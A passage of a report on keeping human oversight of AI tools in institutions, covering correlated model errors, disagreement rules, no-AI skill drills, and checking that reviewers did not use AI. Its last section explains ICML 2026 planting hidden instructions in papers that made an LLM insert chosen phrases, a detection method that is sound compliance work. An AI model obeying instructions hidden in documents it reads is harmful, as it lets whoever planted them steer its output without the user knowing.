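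Models from the same company or built on the same architecture agreed on more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An agency that buys the two best models may therefore get two that make unusually similar mistakes.

Research on code suggests the opposite. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems. Stronger models overlapped less with other models in the tests they failed, apparently because they avoided simple mistakes that the weaker ones shared. Kim and colleagues measured something different, namely whether two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues also left out the largest models of the time. An agency cannot tell from either result whether the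 two tools it is considering will fail together on its own cases.

Forecasts of real events seem closer to a flood estimate than quiz questions or code do. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro describes the three models as one oracle with some noise, and cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

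That description goes too far, because part of the correlation comes from how hard the events were to predict. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, because the same outcomes would determine both. The models are also old. The finding does suggest that consulting three companies' models provides less information than three independent opinions would, but the correlations can't show how much less.

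Spiro also found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT's release correlated strongly (0.87) with the models' biases across five subject areas. The models may have learned these biases from human writing. Five subject areas is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a person who has never used a model can still share some of its errors.

### The objection about baselines

Some of the measured similarity may arise only because certain questions are hard for all models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess agreement between models shrank considerably, and for some pairs became slightly negative.

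Jo and colleagues also showed how this correction can hide real similarity. When they included only OpenAI's models, the correlations almost disappeared, because the method classed a question as hard if all those models missed it. The correlations returned as the researchers added models from other companies. They conclude that claims about "monoculture", their term for excessive similarity between models, depend on the analyst's choice of baseline and set of models. They recommend justifying both choices and checking whether the result holds under other reasonable ones.

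The choice of baseline matters little to an agency that wants to know how many errors will get past two tools. If both tools accept the old flood map, the depot opens in the wrong place, whether they failed because they are alike or because the case was hard. Knight and Leveson made the same point about programs, which in operation either fail together or don't.

The right remedy depends on why two models share an error. If they share it because they come from the same company, replacing one with another company's model may help. If the case is hard for every language model, adding a third supplier won't help, and the agency needs a different method or a person who looks at different evidence.

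### What has to differ

Nogueira and colleagues measured which kinds of difference between program versions make voting more useful. They compared the actual gain from voting among three versions with the gain expected if the versions failed independently. Overall, three versions achieved 43% of that gain, and five achieved 44%.

| What varies among the three versions | Share of the possible gain if all three are the same | Share if at least two differ |
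|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

A mandate should start by requiring different models, because changing the model made the largest difference. Buying from different companies isn't enough. On Helm, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Many products are also built on another company's model, so the contract should require suppliers to name the underlying model and announce any change to it.

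**Training data.** Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors that come from chance in training from errors that come from the data. Running the training process again can help with the first kind but does little for the second. If a type of case makes up a share q of all cases, a training set of n random examples includes none of that type with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a type that occurs once in 1,000 cases, a set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of including none, and every model trained on that set lacks the same information. Buyers of a specialised tool, such as one trained on a single hospital's scans, can ask what data it was trained on. They can rarely check this for large language models, which learn from much of the same public text, so a mandate shouldn't rely on two of them having different training data.

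Littlewood and Miller's formula implies that tools are less likely to fail together if different cases are difficult for each, which is a reason to choose tools that use different methods. A hydrological model that calculates water levels from gauge readings can fail if a gauge is faulty, but a persuasive paragraph in the file doesn't affect its calculation. A language model has roughly the opposite weaknesses. None of the experiments above paired tools this different, so the case for doing so is theoretical, but adding a different kind of tool is probably a better use of money than adding a second language model.

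**Question and evidence.** Nogueira and colleagues tried a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that asked for an unconventional solution, and found that the style barely mattered. The question's content may matter more. All the students and coding agents worked from the same specification, and Ron and colleagues traced some failures to its ambiguous wording about angles. The second official should therefore gather documents independently, as an unassisted second reviewer would, and ask the model an open question, such as "How often will this site flood?", instead of asking it to check the first assessment.

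### Testing for shared errors before buying

An agency can run its current tool and each candidate on past cases whose right answers it knows, then count the errors each candidate shares with the current tool. If two tools err independently, and one makes F₁ errors in T cases while the other makes F₂, the expected number of shared errors is F₁ × F₂ / T. Nogueira and colleagues use this baseline for pairs of programs.

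Suppose the agency's current tool gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, and two other tools are on offer.

| | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's own errors | 80 | 120 |
| Shared errors that independence predicts | 8 | 12 |
| Shared errors found | 40 | 20 |
| Cases on which candidate and current tool disagree | 100 | 180 |
| Share of wrong answers where they agree | 4.4% | 2.4% |

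Candidate B is more accurate than candidate C and would win an ordinary tender, but it repeats 40% of the current tool's errors, while C repeats only 20%. C is the better second tool if the agency can handle 80 more disagreements per 1,000 cases.

The reliability of the result depends more on the number of errors in the test than on the number of cases. If the current tool made 100 errors and the candidate repeated 20 of them, the 20% overlap is accurate to within about eight points. If the current tool made ten errors and the candidate repeated two, the true overlap could be from about 3% to 56%. Agencies whose tools rarely err should therefore collect known mistakes, including old ones, and test candidates on those. The formula for expected overlap doesn't apply to cases selected this way, but agencies can still measure the share of the current tool's errors that a candidate repeats.

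The cases should be private, because a model may have seen published ones in training. People or later events should supply the right answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others tends to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also makes sense to report hard cases separately. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, 66% of pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than chance on ordinary tests, compared with 72% on extreme inputs.

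The test should include the best single tool on its own. No combination in that experiment beat the strongest model. That model solved 98% of the problems it contributed to the comparison, while the best pairing reached 97%. In the repetition of the 1986 experiment, none of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed. If an agency can identify a tool that good, adding a weaker one and taking a vote may make its decisions worse. A second tool is still useful for raising an alarm, because it can detect some of the first tool's errors even if it isn't better.

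For very rare errors, no practical test is large enough. If a test of 1,000 cases finds no shared errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the example of the protection software for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Confirming that by testing alone would take about 30,000 demands without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that for life-critical systems, experiments also can't justify assuming that different versions fail independently. An agency therefore shouldn't multiply two tools' error rates and present the result as its safety level.

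A mandate could make the overlap test its main requirement:

1. For every type of decision that the mandate names, the institution obtains advice from two tools with different underlying models.
2. On a private set of cases that the first tool got wrong, the second tool must get at least 70% right.
3. The institution repeats the test every year and whenever a supplier changes a model.

Candidate C would pass and B would fail. The 70% is an example, and an institution should set its own figure based on how much harm a shared error can do. A second tool could pass by contradicting the first whenever possible, so the institution also needs to limit the second tool's errors on cases the first got right.

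### When the tools disagree

N-version programming uses a vote because a system such as an aircraft's flight controls may need an answer immediately. Some engineers instead designed systems to switch to a safe state when the programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two different programs on separate processors control the slats and flaps (movable parts of the wing). If their outputs differ by more than a set amount for a set time, the system disconnects, and the crew can fly and land safely with backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the results differed.

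Most institutions can stop too, so two tools and a rule to stop when the tools disagree will usually suit them better than three tools and a vote. A vote discards the dissenting answer, which may be the only correct one. If only one of three models detects that the river gauge has moved, the agency shouldn't let the other two outvote it.

The institution has to decide in advance what counts as a disagreement. For the depot, it could be two flood estimates on opposite sides of the legal limit, or estimates that differ by more than a factor of two. Each tool must answer without seeing the other's output. Disagreements go to a human arbitrator under the same conditions as disagreements between reviewers. A third language model is a poor substitute for the arbitrator, since the case is probably hard for language models. The arbitrator should give a reason for the choice, because people tend to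 pick the answer that matches what they already believed.

A red signal only delays a train, but delay can do serious harm to someone in detention or waiting for treatment. For these cases, the rule has to specify what happens in the meantime, such as releasing the person on conditions or starting treatment.

An institution should also have an unassisted reviewer check a random sample of the cases on which the two tools agree. With candidate B, the tools would agree on 900 of 1,000 cases and be wrong in 40 of them, and nothing on the reviewer's screen would distinguish those 40 from the rest. If disagreements suddenly fall, the institution should find out why, because one supplier may have switched to the model that the other uses.

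### When a whole sector uses the same tools

Even an institution that chooses two well-matched tools can contribute to a problem it can't see if every other institution chooses the same two. Kim and colleagues simulated this for hiring with real CVs. Each of up to 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Many firms may reject an unsuitable applicant for good reason, so shared errors don't explain the whole difference. But an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way gains little by applying elsewhere.

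In finance, a similar concern is that institutions with the same risk models take on exposures that look diversified until they all fail together. Spiro cites a 2011 article on this by Andrew Haldane, then responsible for financial stability at the Bank of England, and the ecologist Robert May.

A rule requiring each bank to use two different models wouldn't prevent shared errors across banks if they all used the same pair. Only a regulator can see which models the whole sector depends on, and it could begin by requiring institutions to report the model behind each tool. It could then run its own test cases through the most common models and publish the types of case on which they fail together. Institutions would know which types of case to give to an unassisted reviewer, and the regulator wouldn't have to dictate which tools they buy.

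## Running regular drills without AI

Institutions can use reversion drills, or regular practice without AI, to maintain the skills that human oversight requires. When two AI tools disagree about the flood risk at the chemicals depot, a person has to settle the matter. An unassisted second reviewer has to work out the risk from the river records. Both tasks require staff who can estimate flood risk themselves, but an official who has left the estimates to a model for three years may have forgotten how to make one, and a newer colleague may never have learned.

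### Two purposes that need different drills

A drill can maintain the skill a reviewer needs to judge the AI, or it can make sure the office can keep working when the AI is down. In the opinion article *De-skilling, mis-skilling, never-skilling*, Khozam (2026), a chief pharmacy information officer in England's National Health Service, addresses fading skills by recommending supervision in which staff can safely admit that a skill is slipping. For outages, Khozam recommends printed manual steps, "drilled like a fire alarm".

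Reviewers need the skill of judging without AI every day, including when the AI is working. An official who can't estimate a flood risk is unlikely to notice that the model's estimate is too low. The office needs to operate without AI only during an outage, when it also needs forms, passwords, access to records and enough people.

| | Skill drill | Fallback drill |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Everyone who checks the AI's output | The whole office, including registry and IT staff |
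| Cases | Archived, with known answers | Live |
| Main measure | How many cases each reviewer gets right | How many urgent cases the office decides, and what holds up the rest |
| Who puts a failure right | The reviewer, with a trainer | Managers |

Success in a skill drill doesn't imply success in a fallback drill, or vice versa. Reviewers who do well on archived files may discover during an outage that they can open the river records only through the AI tool. An office may get through an outage by postponing everything that can wait, without finding out whether anyone can still spot a bad estimate. An agency that can wait a week for its AI to come back may not need fallback drills, but it needs skill drills for as long as people are supposed to check the AI.

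Khozam also asks which skills are worth keeping. For oversight, they are the skills a reviewer needs in order to tell when the AI's conclusion is wrong. The official has to know how to estimate flood frequency from gauge readings, but can safely forget how to lay out the report.

### What regulators recommend for manual flying

Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades. An autopilot moves the aircraft's controls, an autothrottle sets engine thrust, and a flight director shows pilots which way to steer. On average, pilots fly by hand for only a small part of each flight, usually take-off and landing.

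*Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123, 2022) is an advisory circular from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. It has no legal force, and airlines may meet the underlying regulations in other ways. Those regulations legally require pilots to train in some manual manoeuvres, such as recovering from a stall and flying with unreliable airspeed readings.

For real flights, the FAA recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially whole flights. It also recommends that pilots practise with different combinations of automatic systems on and off. The captain decides case by case, considering the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against blanket rules such as "never at night", and against quotas such as ten hours a month unless validated scientific evidence supports them. *Manual Flight Operations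 Proficiency*, a 2017 FAA safety alert, had already warned against quotas.

The FAA notes that pilots know many standard training exercises by heart, so good results may not reflect their underlying skill. It recommends adding unexpected scenarios and testing the whole task. A pilot who takes over just before landing, with the aircraft already set up, demonstrates little beyond basic control of the aircraft. A test of a visual approach should therefore start during the descent, when the pilot still has to plan, manage speed and respond to air traffic control. A malfunction exercise should likewise continue until the aircraft has landed, rather than stop once the pilot has it under control.

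European regulators are more cautious about practising with passengers on board. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency that is also non-binding, encourages manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on real flights. The agency wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may do this, and to use flight data to monitor whether manual flying makes flights less precise. Some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

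### Which skills pilots lose

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and found that the pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. When the pilots flew the arrival without autopilot or flight director, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses, although just two of the 16 ever practised flying this way.

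The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the computer that normally tracks the route, only one pilot made no significant errors during the arrival, the approach and the climb after an abandoned landing. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all could still operate the older navigation equipment. They made the serious errors when they failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

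The researchers also disabled the automatic warnings and then made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with another altimeter, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. An official might similarly think a flood estimate looks low but not check the gauge readings.

Seven of the pilots had at least sometimes practised with puzzling readings in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

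Nobody had tested these pilots before they began to rely on automation, so the experiment can't show how much skill they had lost. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that did measure loss directly. In 1971, researchers trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand skills held up well, but their thinking skills deteriorated significantly. US rules reflect this difference. Pilots who haven't flown for almost two years may still fly by sight without passengers, but they lose the right to fly by instruments after six months.

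Hand-flying skills fade too, but detecting the decline takes a precise test. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. Casner and colleagues had counted only large deviations, such as more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, so they would have missed a gradual loss of precision. The long-haul pilots weren't randomly assigned to long-haul flying, so they may have differed from the others in more than practice. Even so, an institution shouldn't assume that its most senior reviewers can do without drills.

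### Why pilots don't practise

Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) covers a survey of training heads and chief pilots at more than 20 airlines. Thirty per cent admitted knowing little about how well their pilots fly by hand. Most favoured practice on real flights, but they were divided over whether to make any of it compulsory.

In their comments, respondents described two obstacles to practising manual flying. Many airlines discourage or forbid it with passengers on board. Where airlines allow it, some pilots avoid it because they fear that an imprecise approach will show up in flight-data monitoring, the routine analysis of recordings from each flight. One respondent added that less experienced pilots practise least.

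The survey was small and asked managers, not pilots, so it can't show how common this fear is. But the fear is understandable, because a pilot who practises risks a flagged deviation and gains nothing the airline can see, while leaving the autopilot on produces a smooth recording. EASA has good reason to recommend monitoring, since an airline must know whether practice is making its flights less safe. The airline can monitor this without letting anyone use recordings of practice flights against individual pilots.

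### The colonoscopy study and its 2026 follow-up

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off.

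The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though the true figure could be from 1.6 to 10.5 points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

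We can't be sure that AI caused the drop, because the study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced it. Poland also suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients who had symptoms or other reasons to be seen. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), warned that the extra workload might explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they were hurrying.

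Another figure from the study is reason for caution. In the second period, doctors who had the AI switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% found before the AI was introduced. Busier clinics or a different mix of patients would lower the rates both with and without AI. Lost skill could produce the same pattern if the AI made up for only part of the loss.

The main follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of patients in whom they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors,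 it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few colonoscopies in the last period.

The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians had also gained nothing measurable from the AI, and perhaps never came to depend on it. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a substantial loss, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

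A three-year study of 53 doctors, summarised in the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), also found no decline in their performance in colonoscopies without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, while the others showed no significant change. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classed the Polish finding as a signal that needs confirmation, which seems right. The colonoscopy evidence justifies measuring unassisted skill regularly, but doesn't show that routine AI use generally destroys that skill.

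### Minimum unaided practice for clinicians

Some doctors want to start drills without waiting for better evidence. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by eye specialists and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, recommends that hospitals consider a minimum amount of practice without AI. Clinicians' results without AI would serve as a baseline for detecting later decline. Where AI has become routine, hospitals could add "surprise breaks" from it, and clinicians would discuss their AI-supported decisions afterwards.

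Medicine has few precedents for these drills. The UK's screening programme for diabetic eye disease regularly tests the people who grade its images, but Ong and colleagues note that most clinicians face no such test after their specialist exams. Airline pilots in the EU, by comparison, must spend 48 hours in simulators every three years.

Ong and colleagues suggest quotas for manual practice, while the FAA advises against quotas that lack evidence. The FAA's caution makes sense for real flights, because a pilot who is short of hours might fly by hand in bad weather to meet a quota. A quota for practice on archived cases endangers nobody, but the number of cases would still be a guess, so an institution should be ready to change it.

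In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing a skill is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Doctors who leave detection to the AI may pay more attention to other parts of the examination, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel. The researchers recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

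Clinicians may welcome practice without AI. In a US survey reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried that relying too much on AI would make them lose skills.

### A skill drill for a desk-based reviewer

None of these studies tested whether drills preserve the judgment of someone who works from files. The design below therefore borrows from flying and medicine, and parts of it are not based on evidence from either field.

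| Part of the drill | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Six cases every three months | Evidence from pilots, whose thinking skills had declined after four months; the number six is a guess |
| Material | Archived cases without any AI output | Practical reasoning |
| Scope | The whole task, from raw file to reasoned decision | Analogy with the FAA's advice |
| Variety | Different kinds of flaw each time | Analogy, with weak support from the 16 pilots |
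| Scoring | Separate marks for noticing, checking and deciding | Analogy with the pilots' instrument failures |
| Poor score | A second set of cases, then coaching | Arithmetic |
| Privacy | Managers don't see individual scores | Analogy with pilots' fear of monitoring |

Archived cases suit this drill because nobody suffers if the reviewer gets one wrong, and because the trainer can know the answer. Later events don't always reveal it. A site with a 2% chance of flooding each year has an 82% chance of staying dry for a decade, so ten dry years are weak evidence that an official was right to call it safe. Planting a flaw is more reliable. The trainer takes a sound case file, replaces the current flood map with an outdated one, and leaves the recent gauge readings where a careful reviewer would look for them. For questions of judgment, two or three specialists can agree on an answer without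 using AI.

Between two and four of the six cases should contain a serious flaw, and the number should vary from drill to drill so that reviewers can't guess the last answers by counting. If every case were flawed, reviewers would learn to object to everything. The flaws should include mistakes that the agency's AI has made, because those are the ones reviewers most need to recognise. The trainer removes any AI summaries and picks cases that the reviewer hasn't handled before.

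Reviewers do the whole task, because checking a finished assessment would give them practice only at the final stage. They receive the raw file, request whatever is missing, write an estimate and a decision with reasons, and state how confident they are.

The trainer gives separate marks for noticing that something is wrong, checking it against another source, and reaching the right decision. An official who notices the low estimate but never opens the gauge readings needs different help from one who notices nothing. Reviewers should discuss the drill within a few days, while they still remember the reasons for their decisions.

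A drill without AI shows whether reviewers can find an error on their own, but not whether they would stand by that finding if AI output confidently contradicted it. Once a year, they should also review six archived cases with AI output, some of it wrong. Reviewers who do badly in both tests have probably lost the skill and need practice. Those who do well alone but badly with the AI are deferring to it, and recording their own judgment before seeing its output may help them more than extra drills.

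### What follows a poor score

Six cases are too few to judge anyone. If the trainer counts fewer than four right decisions as a poor score, a competent reviewer who gets 80% of such cases right will still score poorly about 10% of the time. In an office with 20 such reviewers, about two would score poorly every quarter by bad luck.

A poor score should therefore lead only to a second set of six cases within two weeks. If the second score is also poor, the reviewer gets coaching.

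| | Reviewer who gets 80% right | Reviewer who gets 50% right |
|---|---|---|
| Poor score on one set | 10% | 66% |
| Poor score on both sets in a quarter | 1% | 43% |
| Poor score on both sets at least once in a year | 4% | 89% |

These figures assume that all cases are equally hard and that the reviewer's skill stays the same. The rule rarely flags competent reviewers, but it can take several quarters to identify someone whose skill has declined badly. An agency that can't accept that delay should use more cases rather than a stricter pass mark.

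Pooled results are better for detecting a general decline. Twenty reviewers produce 480 results a year from their regular sets, so a fall from 80% to 74% in the share of right decisions would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. The agency should reuse some cases every year with different reviewers, because otherwise a harder set would look like lost skill. It should also run the first drill before it introduces an AI tool, if it still can, since it can't measure a loss without a baseline.

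Individual scores should go to the reviewer and the trainer, while managers see only pooled figures. Nobody should use the scores in appraisals, promotions or disciplinary cases. Pilots who fear how their flight data will be used can leave the autopilot on. Reviewers can't skip a compulsory drill, but the same fear could tempt them to use AI in secret, and their scores would then not measure their unassisted judgment.

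Confidentiality can't be absolute, because applicants and people living near the depot have a right to competent decisions. If a reviewer still scores poorly after coaching, the trainer should tell the manager, without passing on the scores, that this person can't do unassisted reviews for now. The reviewer returns to that work after passing a new set. Refusing to take part and cheating are matters of conduct that the ordinary staff rules can deal with.

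### A fallback drill for the whole office

In a fallback drill, IT staff switch off the AI and every program that depends on it for a day while staff handle live cases. A drill that uses archived files won't reveal that a database login has expired or that the only person who knows the paper procedure is on leave. Holding drills twice a year is a reasonable start, though no evidence supports that figure. The first drill should be announced in advance and held on a quiet day. Later drills can be unannounced and held on busier days, because real outages also happen without warning and at busy times.

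Drills that use live cases need safeguards. One manager can end the drill at any time. The office excludes decisions that could cause irreversible harm until it has run several drills without trouble. It holds the other decisions until the next day, when a colleague can check them with the AI before they go out.

Suppose the office normally decides 60 cases a day, 10 of them urgent, and decides 25 during the drill. It can handle all the urgent cases, but the backlog grows by 35 a day. A five-day outage would leave 175 cases waiting. If the office can decide at most 65 a day once the AI is back, five more than usual, clearing the backlog would take 35 working days. Managers can then decide whether that is acceptable or whether more people need to learn the manual procedure.

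Some drills should simulate a partial failure, such as an AI that still answers but can't open new documents. The FAA recommends practising with different combinations of systems, and the 747 pilots' results suggest why. On the climb after an abandoned landing, they missed their assigned speed 12 times out of 32 when they steered by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on, but only twice out of 32 without these aids. The numbers are small and office work differs from flying, but staff may well find a half-working tool harder to manage than none.

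During the drill, someone should note every step at which staff had to improvise, and correct the printed instructions the same week.

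## Checking that reviewers and officials did not use AI

If a reviewer secretly consults a model during a skill drill, the score partly measures the model's skill. If the reviewer does this during a second review that is meant to be unassisted, the institution counts the AI's opinion twice while believing it has two separate opinions. Any rule that keeps AI out of a task therefore needs some check on whether people obey it. One unusually well-documented attempt at such a check comes from academic peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication.

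### The no-AI referees at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) relies on volunteer referees, many of whom also submit papers. For each submission, the authors must nominate one of themselves as a referee, called a reciprocal reviewer. Before the 2026 conference, the organisers surveyed past referees about a complete ban on large language models (LLMs). *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% strongly preferred to referee under a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed LLMs. Only 74 of the 500 people surveyed replied, so the figures are rough, but they suggested that any single rule would alienate many referees.

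ICML adopted two policies on the use of LLMs in reviewing. Policy A prohibited LLMs at every stage, except those built into search engines or spelling checkers. Policy B let referees use LLMs to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own text, but not to summarise the paper, assess its strengths and weaknesses, or write the review. Authors could require Policy A for their papers only if they were willing to referee under it themselves. The organisers assigned Policy A only to referees who had chosen it or had said that either policy was fine. Under the rules, a violation could lead to the rejection of the referee's own papers.

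To check compliance, the organisers added instructions to every paper, hidden from human readers, that told an LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. If the phrases turned up in a review, a person checked that the referee hadn't just noticed the hidden text and commented on it.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, a post by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that the organisers flagged 795 reviews (about 1% of all reviews) by 506 referees who had agreed to Policy A. The organisers deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers (about 2% of all submissions) belonging to 398 of these referees. The other 108 had no papers rejected because they weren't reciprocal reviewers for an active submission. The organisers also removed the 51 referees who had more than half of their reviews flagged, and deleted all of their reviews.

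The true number of violations was almost certainly higher. The method catches only careless use, in which a referee gives the whole paper to an LLM and copies the answer into the review. Some careless referees will also have gone undetected, because models didn't always follow the hidden instructions. In the organisers' tests, most models followed them over 80% of the time.

The 1% figure also understates how often referees broke their promise, because it is the number of Policy A violations divided by the number of all reviews, including those written under Policy B. If half of all reviews were written under Policy A, for example, about 2% of those reviews contained a detected violation.

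### Why a false flag was so unlikely

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). It limits false accusations because the organisers choose the phrases for each paper at random, and honest referees don't know which ones they chose. Whatever their writing style, these referees can reproduce the phrases only by luck, and the organisers can calculate how likely that is.

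If the organisers draw one phrase from a list of N, an honest review that happens to contain k of the listed phrases has a k/N chance of containing the chosen one. Rao and colleagues tested one version in which the mark was a five-word opening with 1,200 possible variants. A review can have only one opening, so the chance of a false flag was at most 1 in 1,200. That may be acceptable for a single review, but among 10,000 honest reviews it would allow about eight false accusations.

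ICML used a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two for each paper. Suppose an honest review happens to contain ten phrases from the list. The chance that it contains both of the chosen ones is:

P(false flag) ≈ (10 / 170,000)² ≈ 1 in 300 million

The chance of at least one false flag among many reviews, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate, can't exceed the sum of the chances for each review. For the 30,000 reviews in this example, that sum is about 0.0001. The ten phrases and 30,000 reviews are invented, but Agarwal and colleagues calculated the same overall figure for the real Policy A reviews. If every Policy A referee had obeyed the rule, there would have been only a 1 in 10,000 chance of ICML accusing anyone because of a coincidence.

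The calculation accounts only for coincidence. It can't rule out a clerical mistake, such as matching a review to the wrong paper, so people accused on this evidence still need a way to appeal. A flag also doesn't show how much the LLM contributed. The organisers said it meant only that the referee had used an LLM at some point while composing the review.

### Objections to hidden marks

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in papers in 2026, and some of its referees objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, argued that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the trust peer review depends on, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and helped develop the method, replied that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because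 they were tired of reviews copied from an AI.

Shah is hardly a neutral judge of that support, but concern for trust is also a reason to check. Authors at ICML had asked for referees who wouldn't use LLMs, and the referees had agreed. Without checks, those authors would have been relying on a promise that hundreds of referees broke.

Auer also said that he initially recommended rejecting a paper because he noticed hidden text in it and assumed that its authors were trying to manipulate AI referees. He withdrew the objection when he found similar text in a second paper. NeurIPS said it was telling referees who noticed the marks not to penalise the papers, but this helps only those who ask. It would be safer to tell all referees in advance that the organisers may mark papers, and to ask them to report any hidden text instead of acting on it.

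ICML's method caught 506 people even though it was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. NeurIPS declined to discuss its marks in detail because warning people might defeat the purpose.

The NeurIPS marks may also have been weaker evidence. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instructions in all four papers she refereed. The Transmitter's examples of the phrases include "The claims of the paper", which a referee could easily write without AI. If a conference uses the same ordinary phrases in every paper, the calculation behind ICML's 0.0001 figure no longer applies.

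Atito complained more broadly that hidden marks put too much blame on referees and do not address the larger problems of peer review. This is a fair criticism of using marks to remedy bad reviewing, but not of using them to enforce a specific promise.

A public agency that added hidden text to the chemicals depot's application would be altering a document that may later become evidence. It would therefore have to mark a working copy, keep the original untouched, and tell the applicant that it does this.

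### General AI-text detectors

A general detector estimates from the wording whether an AI wrote a text. It needs no hidden marks, so an institution can run it on any text, including old decisions. But when few people break the rule, even a low rate of false alarms can produce many false accusations.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written reviews and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. A conference runs it on 10,000 reviews.

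| Share of reviews written with AI | AI-written reviews flagged | Human reviews flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |

If b is the share of reviews written with AI, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is:

d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

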